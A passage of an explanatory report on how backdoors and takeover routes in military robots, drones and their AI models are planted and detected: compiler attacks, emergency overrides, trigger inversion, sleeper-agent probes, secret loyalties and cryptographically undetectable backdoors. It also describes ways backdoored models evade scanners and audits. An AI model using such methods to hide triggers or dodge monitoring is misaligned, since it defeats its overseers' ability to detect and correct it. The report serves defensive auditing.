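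ArduPilot and PX4 are separate autopilot programs, but both use MAVLink, a common language for messages between a drone and its operator's station, and Amorim and colleagues report that both inherit its weaknesses. An army that bought drones with each program to avoid relying on one would still have those weaknesses in both. Drones from different suppliers can also share a weakness if the suppliers use the same compilers, signing keys or update servers, or if their engineers all have the same AI model write their code. An army that wants independent stacks therefore has to ask each supplier for a list of its components and tools and compare the lists.

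An attacker may not be able to use every robot they can reach. In the Ukrainian brigade that reported its figures, only 2% of ground-robot tasks were combat. If the same share of the 400 robots were on combat tasks, the attacker would have eight armed robots and 392 carriers, which could still block roads or run people over. The eight armed robots would have only the ammunition and battery charge their crews had already given them, because nobody would resupply them.

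The 40% figure is less comforting because an attacker can wait. If each robot has a 40% chance of being reachable on any one day, independently of other days, about 92% will be reachable at least once in five days (1 − 0.6⁵). The attacker could send each robot its orders when it connects and have them all act at a set time.

### What autonomy changes

A robot that needs no operator gives attackers fewer radio links to use, but it can detect a backdoor's trigger with its own sensors. The attacker then doesn't need to reach any of the robots, let alone 40% of them, and all 1,000 could act together.

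Without a link, the attacker also can't correct the robots if the target moves or the defenders respond, so the payload has to contain the whole plan from the start. This makes a backdoor in autonomous robots better suited to misdirecting them than to commanding them. A payload that makes every drone ignore the enemy or attack its own side on a set date can be fairly simple, but one for seizing and holding a building can't, unless the robots carry an AI system that can plan for itself and is secretly loyal to the attacker.

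Autonomy also leaves fewer people to notice problems. An article in War on the Rocks about uncrewed ships argues that ordinary equipment failures are harder to identify when computers replace the sailors who monitor the machinery. Sabotage that looks like wear would be even harder to spot.

*Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (Scharre, 2016) explains that the damage a failing system can do depends on how dangerous its task is and how long it runs before a human can correct it. A weapon that needs approval for each shot stops when the human refuses, but one that a human only supervises keeps shooting until somebody notices, works out what is happening and intervenes. If nobody can intervene, it may continue until it runs out of ammunition. Ten robots that each attack one target a minute would attack 20 targets if their operators stopped them after two minutes, and 300 if it took half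 an hour.

Scharre worries most that weapons of the same type could all fail in the same way, through hacking or by accident, and turn on friendly forces in large numbers. His preferred remedy is to keep a human in the loop wherever possible. Defense One (2015) compares this to the circuit breakers that halt trading when share prices plunge. For weapons that have to act alone, the Pentagon guide offers a weaker safeguard, letting a human's approval of a target expire after a set time. A robot that loses contact would then run out of approved targets, provided its timing software hasn't been compromised.

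### Every emergency override is also a target

An override has to work when everything else has failed, so designers give it priority over other commands, and an attacker who gains control of it gets the same priority. The drone's parachute was meant as a safety device, but somebody opened it at the wrong moment. If the Iranian engineer's account is true, Iran captured the RQ-170 by exploiting its automatic return to base. On the Vision 60 robot dog, anyone on the internal Wi-Fi could trigger the emergency stop. If a lock disables a weapon after too many wrong codes, an enemy can disable the weapon by entering wrong codes.

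The risk of takeover is a good reason to limit what an emergency override can do. If headquarters can use an override to take the controls of any robot, so can an attacker who gains access to it. An override that can only cut power to the weapon is much less useful to an attacker, who could disarm the fleet but not command it. The same reasoning favours a separate key for each robot's override, so that one stolen key doesn't stop them all.

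Being disarmed at the wrong moment can still lose a battle, and an enemy would benefit from a signal that switched off its opponent's guns. The designer has to decide whether disarmament or takeover is worse. A robot that guards a government building at home should probably stop when in doubt, since a takeover there would be a catastrophe and human guards can replace it. A robot that holds a trench under constant jamming can't stop every time it loses its signal. Supposedly safe responses can also go wrong. The Pentagon guide describes an uncrewed boat that went into its preset safe state after its steering cable snapped, then spun in circles until it ran out of fuel.

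A physical disconnect is a switch or plug that breaks the circuit to the weapon or the antenna. It avoids most of the remote attacks because no software can close the circuit again. Someone has to be next to the robot to use it, which is easy in a depot, where an army could keep every weapon unplugged until the robot leaves on a mission. It is extremely dangerous once an armed robot has started shooting at its own side. A remote switch works from a distance, but it needs a radio receiver, and an enemy can jam the signal or try to fake it. An army could give the receiver its own key and power supply and have a company with no other part in the robot build it, though it would still have to trust that company.

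## How are backdoors found in code and hardware?

An evaluator usually starts with a list of the robot's parts, because nobody can inspect a component they don't know about. For software, this list is called a software bill of materials, and it gives the version and supplier of every program and library in the product. An army with one for each of its robots could have found within minutes which machines carried the backdoored release of xz Utils. But the supplier writes the list and can leave things out, and a list can't reveal a backdoor that nobody has reported yet.

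According to GAO's 2018 report *Weapon Systems Cybersecurity*, Pentagon officials said that the offices buying weapons might not know which industrial control systems were inside them. These small computers run equipment such as a ship's engines or fire suppression.

### Does the program match its source code?

Reviewers who have the source code can look for built-in passwords, undocumented commands and connections to unexpected servers. Automatic scanners cover far more code, but they mostly search for programming mistakes, so they can miss a secret password check that is written correctly. Reviewers can find and fix a deniable backdoor, which is disguised as an ordinary bug, even though they can't tell that someone planted it on purpose.

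Source review misses anything added later, as happened at SolarWinds, so the evaluator also has to check that the delivered program was built from the reviewed source code. This is hard because compiling the same code twice often produces slightly different files. The compiler may record the time, the folder names or the order in which it read the files. For a reproducible build, engineers remove these differences so that the same source code and tools always produce an identical file.

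An army can check that a delivered program matches its source code if the supplier provides the code, the exact versions of its tools and the build settings. The army compiles the code on its own computers and compares the result with the delivered file, bit by bit. This check would have exposed the SolarWinds backdoor, because the intruders swapped the source file only on the company's build server. It would have missed the xz Utils backdoor, which was in the released source package. To find that one, an evaluator would also have had to compare the package with the public repository.

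Matching builds prove little if both sides used the same dishonest compiler, which is the attack Thompson demonstrated. Wheeler (2009), in *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, sets out a test for it. Suppose an army suspects compiler A and has A's source code, s. It also needs another compiler, T, from an unrelated developer. If A(s) means the file that A produces from s, the test runs as follows:

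1. Compile s with A and check that the result is identical to A, so that A(s) = A. This confirms that the army has the right source code and settings. A dishonest compiler passes this check, because it copies its backdoor into the result.
2. Compile s with T to get a new compiler, B = T(s). Its machine instructions differ from A's, because T translates in its own way, but it should behave as the source code specifies.
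3. Compile s again, this time with B, to get C = B(s).
4. Compare C with A, bit by bit.

If A has no backdoor, A and B are the same program in different machine code. They must produce the same output from the same input, so C = B(s) = A(s) = A. If A has Thompson's backdoor, B doesn't, because T built B from clean source code. C doesn't have it either, so C differs from A.

The method assumes that T doesn't insert the same backdoor when it compiles s. T can have bugs and even other backdoors, as long as they don't affect how it compiles s. To go undetected, an attacker would have to corrupt both compilers in matching ways, and the army can make this harder by repeating the test with a third compiler. The computer that runs the test and the program that compares the files must also be trustworthy. If the compiler's output varies from one run to the next, a compiler without a backdoor can fail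 the test.

Wheeler proved mathematically that a match means the compiler corresponds to its source code. He tried the method on four compilers, including the widely used GCC and one with a deliberate backdoor. Somebody still has to read the compiler's source code, because the test would not detect a backdoor written there. A drone buyer may also be unable to run the test, because a chip maker that supplies its own compiler may keep the source code secret.

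### Inspection without the source code

An evaluator who has no source code can analyse the compiled program. Software tools turn the machine instructions into code a specialist can read, although the programmers' comments and the names they gave to variables and functions are gone. The analysis is slow, but it covers what the robot actually runs, including anything that a compiler or build server added. It can still miss a backdoor disguised as an accidental bug among thousands of real ones, and it doesn't cover software that the robot downloads later.

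The evaluator needs a copy of the firmware, either from the supplier or from the robot's memory. Mayoral-Vilches copied all the files from a Unitree G1 and found that Unitree had encrypted the robot's configuration in two layers. He could decrypt configuration files only because Unitree had used fixed keys. Better encryption might have stopped him, so encryption that protects a captured robot's software from an enemy can also prevent its owner from inspecting it. He also cites Quarta and colleagues, who examined industrial robot controllers by hand and found backdoors in the firmware.

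An evaluator can capture a robot's traffic without the supplier's help by running the robot in a shielded room and recording everything it sends by radio or cable. This method revealed that the G1 regularly sends reports to outside servers. Even if encryption hides what a message contains, the evaluator can see where it goes. But traffic capture misses a backdoor that only listens, because it sends nothing. It can also miss one that rarely transmits. A backdoor that contacts its server once every 90 days, at a random time, has only about a 16% chance of doing so during a 14-day test. Moving the robot's clock forward may activate a date-based trigger, but not one that waits for a secret signal.

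To inspect hardware, the army needs robots it can spare for dismantling and a trustworthy example or set of drawings to compare them with. Inspectors photograph and X-ray the circuit boards to look for added or replaced parts. They are likely to find an extra component but unlikely to find a change inside a chip, which can contain billions of transistors. If the supplier altered every robot, inspectors need to examine only one. If someone intercepted and altered five robots out of 1,000, a random sample of 20 has about a 10% chance of including at least one of the five.

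### Hired attackers and DARPA's helicopter

An army can also hire a team of skilled people to try to break in. The team can use all the other methods and test whether the robot's crew notices. But it usually stops after finding one way in, and it is unlikely to guess a well-chosen secret password.

A test team's ability to find backdoors depends heavily on what it is allowed to see. Some weapons officials complained to GAO that testers got more information than an enemy would have. Test organisations and National Security Agency officials replied that the extra access made up for the far greater time and money an enemy would have. The case for extra access is even stronger with backdoors, because an insider who planted one already knows the design.

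The DARPA programme HACMS divided an uncrewed helicopter's software into compartments. The programme's attackers had unusually good access, receiving the design documents, models, analysis results, source code and compiled programs, according to Cofer, Gacek and colleagues in *A Formal Approach to Constructing Secure Air Vehicle Software*. They had broken into the original helicopter within an hour through configuration and memory errors involving other companies' components. When DARPA later gave them the camera's compartment, they gained full administrator control of it, according to *Formally Verified Software in the Real World*.

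Two of the in-flight attacks resembled backdoors. In one, a maintenance device containing hidden malicious software was plugged into the helicopter's USB port and released a virus. In the other, which simulated a hostile supplier, the attackers used the camera software to try to change the helicopter's waypoints and send it into forbidden airspace. The attackers compromised some subsystems but could not stop the aircraft from operating safely. Their final report called the vehicles resilient against "most forms of attack".

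Hackers at a DEF CON challenge also failed to break into the programme's small quadcopter. DARPA (2025) still described the rebuilt helicopter as never successfully hacked, although few people have had the chance to try.

### What a proof covers

The strongest proofs apply to seL4, the small kernel (about 10,000 lines of code) that separates the compartments. Its developers used computer-checked proofs to show that the code always follows its specification. They also proved that no component can gain more authority than the designers gave it, or read or change data without permission. For one type of processor, they extended the proof to the compiled program, which removes the need to trust the compiler and so gives seL4 another answer to Thompson's attack.

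Most of the helicopter's software had no such proof. Engineers rewrote important parts in a programming language that prevents common memory errors, and left the camera running on ordinary Linux. The flight-control computer kept VxWorks, a commercial operating system that nobody had formally verified. Cofer and colleagues accepted this because the flight computer could reach the outside world only through the protected mission computer. This protects well against a hacker with a radio, but it would not stop a backdoor in the flight computer triggered by a timer.

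A proof also depends on its specification. Cofer and colleagues assumed that every command from an authorised user was legitimate, even one to crash the helicopter, because designers can't know what a military user might need to do. If the specification includes an emergency login for the supplier, a proof will only confirm that the login works. Buyers therefore need access to the specification and should read it at least as carefully as the code.

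Besides a backdoor in the processor, the proofs leave out timing channels, in which one program learns another's secrets from how long operations take.

Learned components are even harder to verify. Engineers can specify exactly which messages a radio program should accept, but nobody can write a comparable specification for recognising enemy vehicles in every kind of light, weather and camouflage. A proof that a recogniser stays inside its software compartment doesn't rule out a hidden trigger, and the weapon has to act on the recogniser's output for the recogniser to be useful.

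DARPA says it has since applied the HACMS tools to satellites and self-driving convoy trucks. It later set up PROVERS, a programme to make such proofs practical for ordinary engineers. Collins Aerospace's 2025 work on drones that share software is part of the same line of research. In the original project, Boeing's engineers did most of the rebuilding with some help from the researchers, which gives some encouragement that ordinary engineers can use these methods.

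### What military testers have found

Most weapons have faced much weaker tests and done worse. GAO reported in 2018 that, in cyber tests from 2012 to 2017, nearly all the major weapon programmes the Pentagon tested had flaws that could stop them from carrying out their missions. One two-person team got into a weapon system in an hour and had full control within a day. Another team guessed an administrator's password in nine seconds. A third team took over the operators' terminals and could watch their screens live.

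Operators often didn't notice the testers. One test team worked undetected for several weeks, and another escaped notice even though it was deliberately "noisy". When testers rebooted one system, its operators didn't suspect an attack because unexplained crashes were normal. On another, operators ignored the intrusion alarm because it was always red. Fixes were also slow. In one programme, engineers had corrected only one of 20 flaws found in an earlier test, and testers used the same flaws to take control again.

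GAO reported these vulnerabilities but no backdoors. However, the tests it reviewed were poorly suited to finding backdoors. Most lasted from a few days to a few weeks, and one team had only 41 hours. The tests also did not cover counterfeit parts. In at least one case, testers couldn't attack part of a system because it ran on the contractor's corporate network, where a supplier's hidden access might well begin.

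Later results are mixed. In its report for 2018, DOT&E, the Pentagon office that oversees weapons testing in realistic conditions, noted that attack teams were having more trouble getting into networks or staying there, but estimated that defences weren't improving faster than enemies' abilities. In fiscal 2023, DOT&E found that fairly simple cyberattacks by radio critically disrupted missions, which is a bad sign for robots that depend on a radio link.

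In DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026), testers judged six of 12 systems survivable, compared with 40 of 132 over the previous nine years. With only 12 systems, the improvement could easily be due to chance. The figures cover physical as well as cyber attacks, but cyber vulnerabilities were the main reason the other six fell short. Some networks and subsystems were still off limits to cyber testers. DOT&E recommended cyber assessments of the facilities that produce weapons software and of their supply chains, which would bring testers closer to where a supplier could insert a backdoor.

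DOT&E now has fewer people to do this. In 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut its civilian posts from 126 (106 of them filled) to 30, according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026). Hegseth said the cuts would save $300 million a year and remove bureaucracy. GAO reported in June 2026 that 90 of the 173 programmes on the office's oversight list had since come off it, though DOT&E still counted 173 at the end of September 2025. Some had ended or merged, but DOT&E had decided that others no longer needed its oversight. Staff told GAO that they now covered weapons outside their expertise and that the cuts made undocumented flaws more likely.

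### The Army's warning about its own prototype

Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2) is a US Army system that connects soldiers, sensors, vehicles and commanders. Anduril, an American maker of drones and military software, built the prototype with partners including the data-analysis company Palantir. On 5 September 2025 Gabriele Chiulli, the Army official responsible for authorising the prototype, wrote in an internal memo that the Army should treat it as "very high risk". An enemy was likely to gain lasting, undetectable access to it, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Anduril and Palantir battlefield communication system ‘very high risk,’ U.S. army memo* (2025).

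Chiulli objected that any authorised user could open every application and all the data, whatever their clearance, and that the system kept no log of what they did. It also ran other companies' applications that the Army had not checked. One had 25 serious flaws in its code, and three others each had more than 200 flaws that still needed to be assessed. The Army, Chiulli wrote, "cannot verify that the software itself is secure". The memo did not allege a backdoor, but without logs or code checks the Army would have had little chance of finding one.

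Anduril replied that the memo was an "outdated snapshot" and that it had already dealt with the problems during normal development. Palantir said no vulnerabilities had been found in its platform. Chiulli's superior, Leonel Garciga, said the memo was part of a process that had helped the Army find and reduce such flaws. Washington Technology's *Army to test next-gen C2 prototype for the second time since July* (2025) reports that Anduril's founder, Palmer Luckey, said the company had simply turned on features that its software already had but the first prototype lacked. Luckey also accused whoever leaked the memo of bad faith.

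Luckey's explanation is plausible for the missing logs and access controls, since these are often settings. It doesn't explain how the other companies' code became safe. The Army kept the system. In 2026 it chose Anduril to lead the shared data layer under a ten-year contract worth up to $20 billion, according to DefenseScoop (2026).

By August 2026 the system brought together more than 40 applications from over 60 suppliers, some of them for drone operations. Army officials told reporters that every application now goes through code scans, risk assessments and technical reviews before use, and that scanning continues afterwards. Axios' *How the Army is securing its AI battlefield future* (2026) reports that in a recent test, monitoring software detected odd behavior in one application and automatically isolated it while investigators checked it. If the officials' account is accurate, this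 is progress, but monitoring of this kind would miss a dormant backdoor.

### The access a buyer needs

To use all these methods, a buyer needs the source code for every version it installs, along with the compilers, build settings and parts list. It also needs the update history, showing who changed what and when, because a suspicious change is much easier to find than a suspicious line among millions. The contract should let the buyer's testers dismantle robots and attack the supplier's update servers. If they can test only the robot, they can't examine the update servers, which are the most useful route for a hidden takeover.

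Suppliers have some good reasons to resist sharing source code. It is often their most valuable property, and a government that holds it could pass it to a competitor. A leaked copy would help enemies find flaws. Much of the code may belong to other firms, so the supplier may have no right to share it. Other reasons are less admirable. Reviewers might find embarrassing mistakes that cost money to fix, and a buyer who understands the software can hire somebody else to maintain it. DOT&E reports that the US Air Force still can't maintain its F-22A fighters without contractors, because its staff rely on Lockheed Martin to diagnose hardware failures.

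A common compromise is to let the buyer's reviewers read the code in a locked room at the supplier's offices. This protects the supplier's secrets, but the reviewers should also be able to compile the code there and compare the result with software copied from a robot they picked themselves.

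## Can an audit find a hidden trigger or loyalty in a trained model?

Auditors can find some hidden triggers, particularly in small models, if they have the model's weights and clean models for comparison. They do much worse when they can only run the model, and no known method can certify that a large model is free of backdoors.

### What 10,000 clean tests show

If testers run a target recogniser on 10,000 images and see no dangerous mistakes, they can be 95% confident that the true rate of such mistakes is below about 0.03%. If the rate were p, the chance of seeing no mistakes would be (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/10,000. Statisticians call this the rule of three, because the limit is roughly three divided by the number of tests.

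The limit holds only for situations like those tested, which are unlikely to include a well-chosen trigger. If the trigger is a secret 40-bit number, it has 2⁴⁰ (about 1.1 trillion) possible values, so 10,000 random tests would have about a 9 in a billion chance of hitting it. At 1,000 random tests a second, testers would need about 24 years to have a 50% chance of finding it.

Triggers in language models are often easier to set off than that. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) reports that part of a trigger phrase, or a garbled version of it, frequently activates the payload. In some models a single token (a word or fragment of a word) is enough. But an attacker can train a model to ignore inexact versions of the trigger, as *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* points out.

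### Reconstructing the trigger

In 2019, IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, announced TrojAI, a programme to detect backdoors in finished models. Its researchers planted backdoors in some models, mixed them with clean ones and challenged outside teams to tell them apart. One of the programme's examples is a model that classifies a soldier as a civilian when a particular insignia is visible (Sawers, *Trojan force*, March 2026).

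*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes two main methods for detecting backdoors. Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in a model's weights without running the model. It is fast, and works best on small models when auditors have other models for comparison. Trigger inversion works backwards from the payload to find the trigger. For an image recogniser, a program starts with a rough patch, measures how strongly it pushes the model towards a suspicious answer, and repeatedly adjusts the patch to strengthen that effect. Inversion needs far more computing power but was arguably more successful, especially as the models grew.

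A reconstructed trigger is most useful if a person can recognise it. One TrojAI team entered a competition in which 100 people tried to identify reconstructed image triggers from a list of eight options. From the team's reconstructions, 92% recognised a clownfish patch and 82% a smiley face, but only 5% recognised an elephant-skin texture, which is worse than guessing. An army would probably find a camouflage pattern harder to recognise than a painted symbol.

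Detectors also raised false alarms over what Reese and colleagues call natural trojans, shortcuts that a clean model learns by accident. For example, a model that has seen cows only in fields may treat grass as evidence of a cow. An alarm is therefore weak evidence of sabotage. The army should still investigate it, because an enemy who discovers an accidental shortcut can exploit it too.

Backdoors that work only some of the time may be harder to detect. The programme scored each detector by the chance that it rates a randomly chosen compromised model as more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The four best detectors scored 1.0 on a set of language models whose triggers all worked more than 95% of the time. When the researchers tried them on 12 models with less reliable triggers, the score fell to about 0.5 in the worst case. In an earlier round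 with question-answering models, however, the median drop was under 0.05. Any such weakness matters to weapons buyers because even an unreliable trigger can be useful in battle.

Microsoft's scanner can detect many of the simplest backdoors in language models. It gets a model to repeat fragments of text it memorised in training, picks out suspicious phrases, and checks whether each one dominates the model's attention and makes its output unusually predictable. It found 36 of 41 backdoored models with a fixed payload and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones, though with so few clean models the true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 21% (at 95% confidence). Reese and colleagues are therefore too pessimistic about the simplest backdoors when they conclude that the number of possible inputs makes traditional detection methods "obsolete and computationally infeasible" for today's largest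 language models.

The scanner did less well when the payload varied. It reconstructed a working trigger for most of the six models that wrote insecure code. Microsoft tested models of up to 14 billion parameters and has not tried the scanner on models that also take images, as a robot's planner probably would.

### Comparing a suspect model with clean ones

Auditors can compare a suspect model with clean ones to learn which of its features are normal. In *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, Khilar (2026) subtracts the weights of the public model from which the suspect was adapted from the suspect's own weights, then ranks the roughly 50,000 tokens in the vocabulary by how strongly the difference acts on each. That ranking is nearly useless by itself, because two unrelated clean adaptations of the same model produce similar rankings, with a correlation of 0.78. Khilar therefore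 compares each token's score with its scores in about five clean adaptations and picks the token that stands out most.

For all 14 ordinary backdoors tested in two small language models, the method's top-ranked token was part of the real trigger. The method did this without running the suspect model or using examples of its bad behaviour. But Khilar also found in tests that attackers who knew about the method could train a model to defeat it completely while the backdoor still worked every time. A supplier that knows which scanner the army uses could do the same.

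*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (Haselhorst, Flek and Mai, 2026) describes an audit that does not require the exact model the suspect was trained from. The auditors take a public model that they assume is clean and train it to copy the suspect's internal activity on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. Those prompts almost certainly omit the trigger, so the copy does not learn the hidden behaviour. The auditors then run both models on a wider range of prompts and examine those where the models' internal activity differs most. These prompts tend to include subjects close to the trigger, even if nobody has guessed the trigger itself.

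They ranked 518 groups of prompts in this way for eight models with backdoors. On a scale where 1 means that the most relevant groups all came first, the top ten scored between 0.30 and 0.80, compared with about 0.01 to 0.02 for a random order. The one evasion they tried did not work without weakening the backdoor. However, they had deliberately included some prompts on subjects near the triggers because they assumed any large collection would contain a few. That is fair if the trigger is a political topic but less so if it is a meaningless string of characters.

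### Reading the model's internal activity

A probe is a simple formula that uses the numbers inside a running model to estimate whether the model is about to misbehave. Anthropic's *Probes catch sleeper agents* describes probes for the company's "Sleeper Agents" models. The researchers recorded a model's internal activity on a question such as "Are you doing something dangerous?", once with the answer yes and once with the answer no. The difference between the two recordings gave them a direction, and they measured how far each new prompt moved the model's activity along it. The probe separated prompts that set off the payload from harmless ones with a score above 0.99 on the 0.5-to-1 scale that TrojAI used, although the researchers had built it without any examples of the trigger or the payload.

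The method may work less well than this result suggests. The best of 1,000 random directions scored 0.953, which suggests that the trigger leaves an unusually obvious trace in these models. Anthropic warns that the trace may be a by-product of how its researchers inserted the backdoors. The scores of TrojAI's probes also depended on the kind of backdoor. They averaged 0.998 when training had placed the payload immediately after the trigger, but 0.865 when it could come anywhere later in the text. Those probes also had an easier task because the researchers built them from examples of the actual trigger.

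A probe can catch a trigger only when one appears, so it would add little to an inspection before delivery. It is more useful as an alarm on a robot in service, if it rarely goes off by mistake. A camera that takes 30 frames a second produces 108,000 an hour, so a probe that wrongly flagged one frame in 1,000 would raise 108 false alarms every hour.

Auditors can also use interpretability tools, which try to break a model's internal activity into features that people can understand. The best-known test is a 2025 study by Marks and colleagues, *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*, in which one group trained models with hidden objectives and other teams tried to discover them without being told what they were. Lamerton and Roger (2026) report in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* that interpretability tools could recover the hidden objectives, but questioning the model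 never worked under realistic conditions. Reese and colleagues are more cautious, and report that auditors can struggle to isolate a particular backdoor with these tools unless they already have labelled examples.

Auditors who find the features involved in a backdoor can't necessarily switch it off. In *LLM Forensics*, Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026) studied harmless triggers that made models switch from English to French or German. Many internal features responded reliably to the trigger, but suppressing them rarely stopped the switch. Features in the main stream of information through the model's layers gave more control. Similarly, when Khilar restored every weight the method had examined to its original value, the backdoor still worked 97% of the time.

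### Secret loyalties and the training data

A secret loyalty is harder to find than an ordinary trigger because the model may favour its hidden principal in many situations and ways. A scanner that looks for one fixed phrase and one fixed response is therefore poorly suited to finding it. Lamerton and Roger found that black-box audits, which test a model only through its inputs and outputs, failed when the auditors did not know whom the model favoured and seldom succeeded even when they did.

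Screening the training data worked better. Lamerton and Roger drew 100 random conversations from each of several data sets and had an AI model rate how concerning each conversation was, from 1 to 5. The table shows how many of the top-rated conversations were poisoned.

| Poisoned share of the data | Conversations rated 5 | Poisoned ones among them |
|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | 7 | 5 (71%) |
| 6.25% | 5 | 3 (60%) |
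| 3.125% | 3 | 1 (33%) |

These counts are tiny, and they show how many alarms were right but not how many poisoned conversations the monitor missed. Random samples of 100 should have contained about twelve, six and three poisoned conversations, so the monitor probably gave its top rating to between a third and a half of them. That may be enough for an audit, since one confirmed example would justify reading everything else from the same source.

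Sampling would fail against a much smaller amount of poisoned data, such as the 250 documents that Souly and colleagues put into the training text of their largest models. A random sample of 100 documents would have had roughly one chance in 6,000 of including any of them, so an auditor would have to screen the whole collection. Lamerton and Roger also warn that attackers can write training examples that look innocent to a monitor. A dishonest supplier could more easily hand over a clean data set and train on a different one.

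For a drone's recogniser, screeners would look for mislabelled photographs, such as tanks labelled as empty ground. People can check these by eye, and a cluster of errors involving the same marking would be strong evidence of tampering.

### A proof that some backdoors are undetectable

Better tools won't catch every backdoor, because cryptographers have proved that some are undetectable if certain mathematical problems are as hard as they appear. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) defines a backdoor as a pair of procedures. The first trains a classifier h̃ and produces a secret key. The second uses the key to turn any input x into a slightly different input x′ that gets the opposite answer, h̃(x′) = −h̃(x). The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient test can distinguish h̃ from an honestly trained classifier h appreciably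 better than by guessing. A test is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem.

Their first theorem applies to any classifier and covers auditors who can only query the model. The attacker adds a hidden check for a digital signature, like those that protect software updates, and only the holder of the private key can produce an input that passes. If the signature scheme is secure, an efficient auditor can't find even one input on which the original and backdoored models differ. Even after seeing some triggered inputs, the auditor can't make a new one. The theorem doesn't rule out finding the check by inspecting the weights.

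The second theorem covers auditors who have the weights and the training data, but only for two simple kinds of network. The attacker trains the network normally on the correct data and tampers only with the random numbers used in training. For one kind, which uses random Fourier features, detecting the backdoor would require solving the Continuous Learning With Errors problem. That problem is as hard as certain problems about lattices (grids of points), which cryptographers also use to design codes that should resist quantum computers. For the other kind, which has one hidden layer of randomly chosen units, the proof assumes that Sparse PCA is hard, meaning that no efficient method can find a faint pattern hidden in random data.

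Goldwasser and colleagues conclude that anyone who uses a classifier from an untrusted party must assume the risk of a backdoor. That conclusion holds for an army that can only query the model. It is less clear that it holds for an army with the weights of a modern target recogniser, which has many layers and learns most of its weights from data. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) point out in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* that the backdoor based on Continuous Learning With Errors gives its owner no real advantage, because someone without the key can efficiently produce stronger attacks on the same model.

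Their own result extends to deep networks, and even an auditor with unlimited computing power could hardly distinguish the backdoored weights from weights without a backdoor. The key's owner can change any input substantially while keeping the model's output almost the same, which nobody else can do efficiently. However, the proof requires the network's first layer to be a fixed random compression of the input, and it limits how much the later layers can stretch or shrink differences between their inputs. Ordinary image recognisers learn their first layer, so the proof doesn't apply to them, but a supplier that controlled the design could choose a network to which it does apply.

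### Defending without detecting

These proofs concern what auditors can learn from a finished model, so an army can respond by controlling how the supplier makes it. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that the customer could provide the random numbers for training, or that several parties could generate them jointly. The supplier would then have to prove that it ran the agreed procedure. Proving this takes much more computation than the training itself. It also helps only if the army already knows what procedure it wants, and an army that hires a supplier for its expertise usually doesn't.

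Kaneko (2026) argues in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* that control over the data and the training procedure would also rule out the cryptographic backdoors. Suppose an attacker can only label training examples according to a secret rule. If m examples are enough to train that rule into the model, a defender with m examples labelled the same way can run the same training and get a model that also applies it. The attacker therefore cannot install a rule that is too hard for the defender to recover this way.

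Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. When the secret rule was easy, the attackers' models applied it with 86% to 94% accuracy, and the defenders' reconstructions were 85% to 93% accurate. When the rule was cryptographically hard, both stayed at about 50%, which is chance. The argument depends on the defender already having enough examples of inputs that do and don't set off the backdoor, and obtaining the first one may be the hardest part. It also offers little protection against a dishonest supplier, who can edit the weights directly, though it is more reassuring about outsiders who can only poison data.

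Retraining the finished model is cheaper but less dependable. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that the signature backdoor can survive further training, but left open whether the backdoors in their second theorem can. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* cites more encouraging experiments, in which specialised retraining weakened backdoors even when the trigger was unknown. Reese and colleagues still regard complete removal as unsolved, because defenders can't be sure nothing is left.

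A defender can also try to block the trigger while the model is running. Adding random noise to every image can disrupt a trigger that depends on tiny changes, but the defender has to know roughly how large those changes are. An attacker who expects the noise can design a trigger that survives it, and adding enough noise to stop that trigger may leave the recogniser unable to identify objects reliably.

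Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, offer a stronger guarantee for some tasks. They compare it to washing your hands, which removes germs whether or not you can see any. Their simplest example is a program that adds two numbers, x and y, but gives wrong answers for 15% of inputs. To compute x + y, the user picks a random number u, asks for x + u and y − u, and has the program add the two answers. The u's cancel, so the result should be x + y, but the program almost never sees the original pair. If the errors are independent, all three steps are correct about 61% of the time (0.85³). Repeating this with new random numbers and taking the most common answer makes a mistake very unlikely.

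The proofs cover tasks whose correct answers nearly follow certain simple mathematical rules, such as a linear formula. Nobody has shown how to replace a photograph of a tank with several random photographs and work out from their labels what the original showed. An army could probably get closest by buying two recognisers from unrelated suppliers, trained on separate data, and referring disagreements to a person. This would expose a marking that fooled only one of them, even if nobody knew about the marking beforehand.

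### What a military buyer has to ask for

Reese and colleagues recommend that organisations set up a dedicated team or certification body to test AI models before critical use. They recommend combining this testing with monitoring in service and checks on where the data and models came from. How much the team or body can achieve depends on what the supplier gives it.

| What the supplier provides | What auditors can do with it | What they could still miss |
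|---|---|---|
| Permission to run the model | Measure ordinary accuracy and try suspected triggers | Almost any rare trigger, and most secret loyalties |
| The weights | Reconstruct triggers, build probes and use interpretability tools | Backdoors designed to evade those tools |
| The original model and several clean adaptations | Separate suspicious changes from normal ones | A backdoor that was already in the original model |
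| All the training data, with its sources | Screen for poisoned examples and wrong labels | Innocent-looking poison, or data the supplier withheld |
| Training code, settings, starting weights and random numbers | Repeat the training and compare the results | Poison in the data, which the repeat would reproduce |

A meaningful audit needs all five. The weights are the minimum, because none of the scanners or probes described here works without them, or with only an online connection to the supplier's model. Repeating the training is the best check that the supplier used the data it handed over. This would be affordable for a small drone recogniser but hardly for a large language model, which is a good reason to prefer small, specialised models in weapons. The clean models should come from someone other than the supplier, or the army may compare one compromised model with another.

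An audit also covers only one version of the weights. The army should record a cryptographic fingerprint of the file it examined and have each robot check its own file against that fingerprint before loading the model. Every update needs its own audit, which is hard to keep up in a war, when recognisers need frequent retraining. An army that can't audit that fast would be better off doing the retraining itself, on data it has already screened.

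## May a supplier keep the power to stop or change a weapon it has sold?

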